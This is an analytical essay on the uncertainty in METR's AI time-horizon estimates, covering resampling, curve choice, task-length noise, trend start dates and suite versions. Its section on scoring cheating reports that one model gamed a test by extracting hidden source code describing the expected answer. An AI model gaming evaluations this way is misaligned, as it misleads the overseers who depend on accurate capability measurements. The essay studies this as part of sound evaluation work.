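Resampling whole families is important because similar tasks and repeated attempts provide less evidence than the same number of independent results would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. An interval that counted every attempt as separate evidence would be much too narrow.

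### Why the upper limit stretches

METR can set an upper limit on a model's horizon only if the suite contains tasks that the model usually fails. In its January update, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

The improvement did not last. In April, the journalist Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer and none is longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit is an extrapolation.

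Part of the reason is that the curves of strong models are shallow. If Opus 4.6 succeeded at 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would double to about 24 hours. A few successes or failures on long tasks can therefore change the estimate a lot.

Resampling can also remove the longest tasks altogether. Suppose the five longest tasks belong to three of the suite's 79 families. The chance that a resample contains none of them is

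(1 − 3/79)^79 ≈ 0.05.

A 95% interval leaves out only the highest 2.5% of resamples at its upper end, so it would still include some resamples without any of these tasks. In those resamples, the fitted horizon depends entirely on shorter tasks, most of which a strong model solves.

METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. It publishes a horizon only when it has an estimate it can "stand behind", so a model may lack one because it is too capable for the tasks. That would be another case of values missing not at random. The page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no horizon, although METR's limited capacity may explain these gaps.

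### Three ways to score cheating

The bootstrap takes the scoring of each attempt as given. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts:

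| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, while the upper end of the standard interval is only eight times its lower end. Leaving out the cheating attempts is the complete case analysis described earlier. This choice isn't neutral, and it removed all the data on several informative long tasks. The resulting upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

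The other two treatments work much like worst-case bounds on what the model could do without cheating. One assumes that it would have failed every task on which it cheated, and the other assumes that it would have succeeded. The true figure is probably between them, since the model may have cheated on some tasks that it could have solved.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, which favours the low end of the table. This evidence is also limited, because OpenAI supplied the scores and reasoning from the trend would miss a sudden break in it.

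### Changing the curve

A mistake in the curve fitting led METR (2026) to publish a note in March on how much its modelling choices affect the results. Until 3 March, the fit included a penalty on steep curves (regularization). The penalty made the curves too shallow, which pushed the strongest models' 50% crossing points toward longer tasks. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The intervals could not have revealed it, because the fit to every resample included the same penalty.

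The logistic curve is also very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. METR showed this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

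METR then tried eleven alternatives to its standard fit. One gave all the models the same slope, and another allowed a small chance of failure even on the easiest tasks. Others used curves with thicker tails or gave less weight to surprising results. Four dropped the logistic shape and followed the data more locally. Across these methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two.

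To compare the methods, METR left out one task family at a time and predicted each model's results on it. The common slope gave the best predictions. Based on METR's figures, the common slope would give Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 8.4 hours, well below the published 12.

*How to game the METR plot* makes a related criticism using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR estimated the model's horizon at 59 minutes, but it succeeded at about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long. It failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve. A method that followed the data more closely would have put the horizon nearer two hours, but that estimate would also be fragile because there were only 14 samples between one and four hours.

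Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve shared by all the models, and found that tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

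Their flexible curve predicted results on held-out task families better than the common-slope version on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For these models, the choice of curve can matter more than the choice of tasks. The flexible curve changes the estimates less for the most capable models.

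### Uncertain task lengths

Human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more have measured human times, so most of the lengths at the top of the suite come from expert estimates, which are less accurate. The longest recorded times are also likely to be too long, for the same reason that estimation errors inflate the number of models above a compute threshold.

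METR estimated how noise in the task lengths affects horizons by adding more noise, measuring the increase in the horizon, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, its result implies that adding as much noise again would multiply the horizon by about 1.56. Removing the existing noise should then divide the horizon by 1.56, which gives 7 hours 38 minutes. This correction is very uncertain, because adding that much noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

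Here are the main alternatives for Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 h |
| Same slope for all models | About 8.4 h |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

The result for private tasks shows how much a few tasks can matter. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, including all five that come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on most of those five. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at this kind of optimisation problem, so excluding the public tasks may remove evidence of real ability as well as any effect of contamination.

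All the values in the table are within the interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR concludes that reasonable choices generally stay inside its intervals. But the alternatives are all below the published estimate, while the interval extends much further above it than below. The interval is therefore misleading about the likely direction of error. Eight hours is probably easier to defend than 12 as a central estimate, because the best-predicting curve and the noise correction both lead to it.

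### The start date and the growth rate

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of frontier models' horizons and reports the slope as a doubling time. It is more confident in the slope than in any single horizon, because the models are tested on the same tasks and many of the errors in their estimated horizons cancel. The slope still depends on where the line begins. The last column below shows when each trend would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours), starting from the 320 minutes METR estimated for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

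| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth a year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6x | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9x | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17x | February 2027 |

METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. The other two doubling times fall outside it. All three could be right if growth has been speeding up, because each is an average over a different period. The interval covers sampling error in the trend since 2023, but a forecaster also has to decide which period is the best guide to the future.

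A trend line that starts in 2019 gives weight to models such as GPT-2, whose developers used very different training methods, while one that starts in 2024 rests on few models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven from 2024 and 2025, and they expressed low confidence in that trend. Analysts who choose a later start date after noticing that recent models are above the line also tend to exaggerate a speed-up. *METR Time Horizons* treats the January update as evidence of tenfold growth a year but expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending.

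METR calculated these doubling times before it corrected the regularization mistake. The correction should affect them much less than the start date does. If it lowered horizons by a percentage that rose steadily from zero in early 2024 to 20% in late 2025, the shortest doubling time would increase from 88.6 days to about 92.

### What a set of fits shows

Each set of alternative curves, scoring rules or start dates is an ensemble. It shows which conclusions depend on a particular choice. For example, the horizon has grown quickly whichever start date an analyst uses, but the forecast date for one-month tasks can move by almost a year and a half.

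As with any unweighted ensemble, the spread isn't a probability interval, because it depends on which curves METR chose to try. Ten more slight variations on the logistic curve would add ten estimates near 12 hours without adding any evidence, so the share of fits below ten hours isn't the probability that the true horizon is below ten hours.

All eleven curves also use the same tasks and human times, so they share any errors in those. Their estimates for Opus 4.6 differ by a factor of 1.5, while the bootstrap interval spans a factor of 13, so treating the spread of the curves as the total uncertainty would leave out most of it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard bootstrap interval leaves out most of the uncertainty, because the scoring affects the estimate more than the sample of tasks does. A weighted mixture like the one for Grok 4 could include uncertainty from both the analysis choices and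 the sample of tasks.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits its own trend to METR's horizons and bootstraps it by resampling the models 10,000 times, whereas METR resamples tasks. The paper's bands therefore show how much the trend depends on which models are included, but not uncertainty about METR's tasks. The paper also follows METR's rule of omitting models with horizons above 16 hours, which avoids unreliable values. However, the rule removes a model that is ahead of the trend and keeps a weaker one released in the same month, so the fitted growth may be too slow.

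Kwa and colleagues varied several sources of error one at a time, including the tasks, the models and the human times, and recorded how each changed the predicted date of a one-month horizon. Their overall 80% interval for that date ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. They warned that the interval excluded most of their uncertainty, which came from future changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work.

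### Comparing two versions of the suite

When METR moved from version 1.0 of its task suite to version 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though most of the models and tasks were the same. Estimated horizons fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but attributes only a small part of the difference to that.

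Costa compared the two versions using seven systems with a horizon on both. On a logarithmic scale, Costa found a slope of 1.21 for new horizons against old ones, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. At a slope of 1.21, a model with ten times another's horizon on the old suite would have about 16 times the other's horizon on the new one.

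The interval only just excludes 1. If the true slope were 1.21, a study of this size would detect a difference from 1 only 63% of the time. Costa calculates that detecting a slope of 1.1 with 80% power would take about 31 systems with a similar spread of horizons. Small studies that find a significant difference tend to overestimate it. The regression also treats the old horizons as exact, although they have errors of their own.

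METR's January table lists seven models with both values, and the same calculation on those gives a slope of 1.26. Costa used values from August, after METR had lowered its estimates for recent models, which probably explains the difference. Five of the seven models had old horizons between 56 and 289 minutes, and the other two, both versions of GPT-4, had horizons of 5 and 9 minutes. Without the GPT-4 versions, the slope falls to 1.03, though the remaining five models are too close together to rule out a slope of 1.2. Costa left out one system at a time and got slopes between 1.13 and 1.28, but that test can't show what happens when both GPT-4 versions are missing.

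The GPT-4 horizons are also in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is a weak predictor of difficulty for AI. In that range, a small change in GPT-4's success rate can move its horizon by several minutes, which is a large change on a logarithmic scale. The faster growth on the new suite may therefore come more from the difficulty of measuring GPT-4 than from new information about recent models.

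### Longer tasks and real work

METR released a new version of its time-horizon chart on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the new version adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The accompanying study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes robustness checks and diagnostics for the time horizons.

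Longer tasks should help set upper bounds on strong models' horizons. But timing people on projects that take weeks is expensive, and if METR relies on estimates instead, errors in task length will matter more. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond 30 hours. If it levels off again, a large jump in the horizon would be easy to achieve, and a straight-line fit would not show the plateau.

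None of the intervals covers the difference between METR's tasks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the 80%-success time horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a reason not to apply METR's growth rate to research work in general, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because horizons can grow at different rates on different kinds of task.

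The length of a time horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. On a small set of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models performed as the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio applied to the whole suite, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work for someone who already knew the project.
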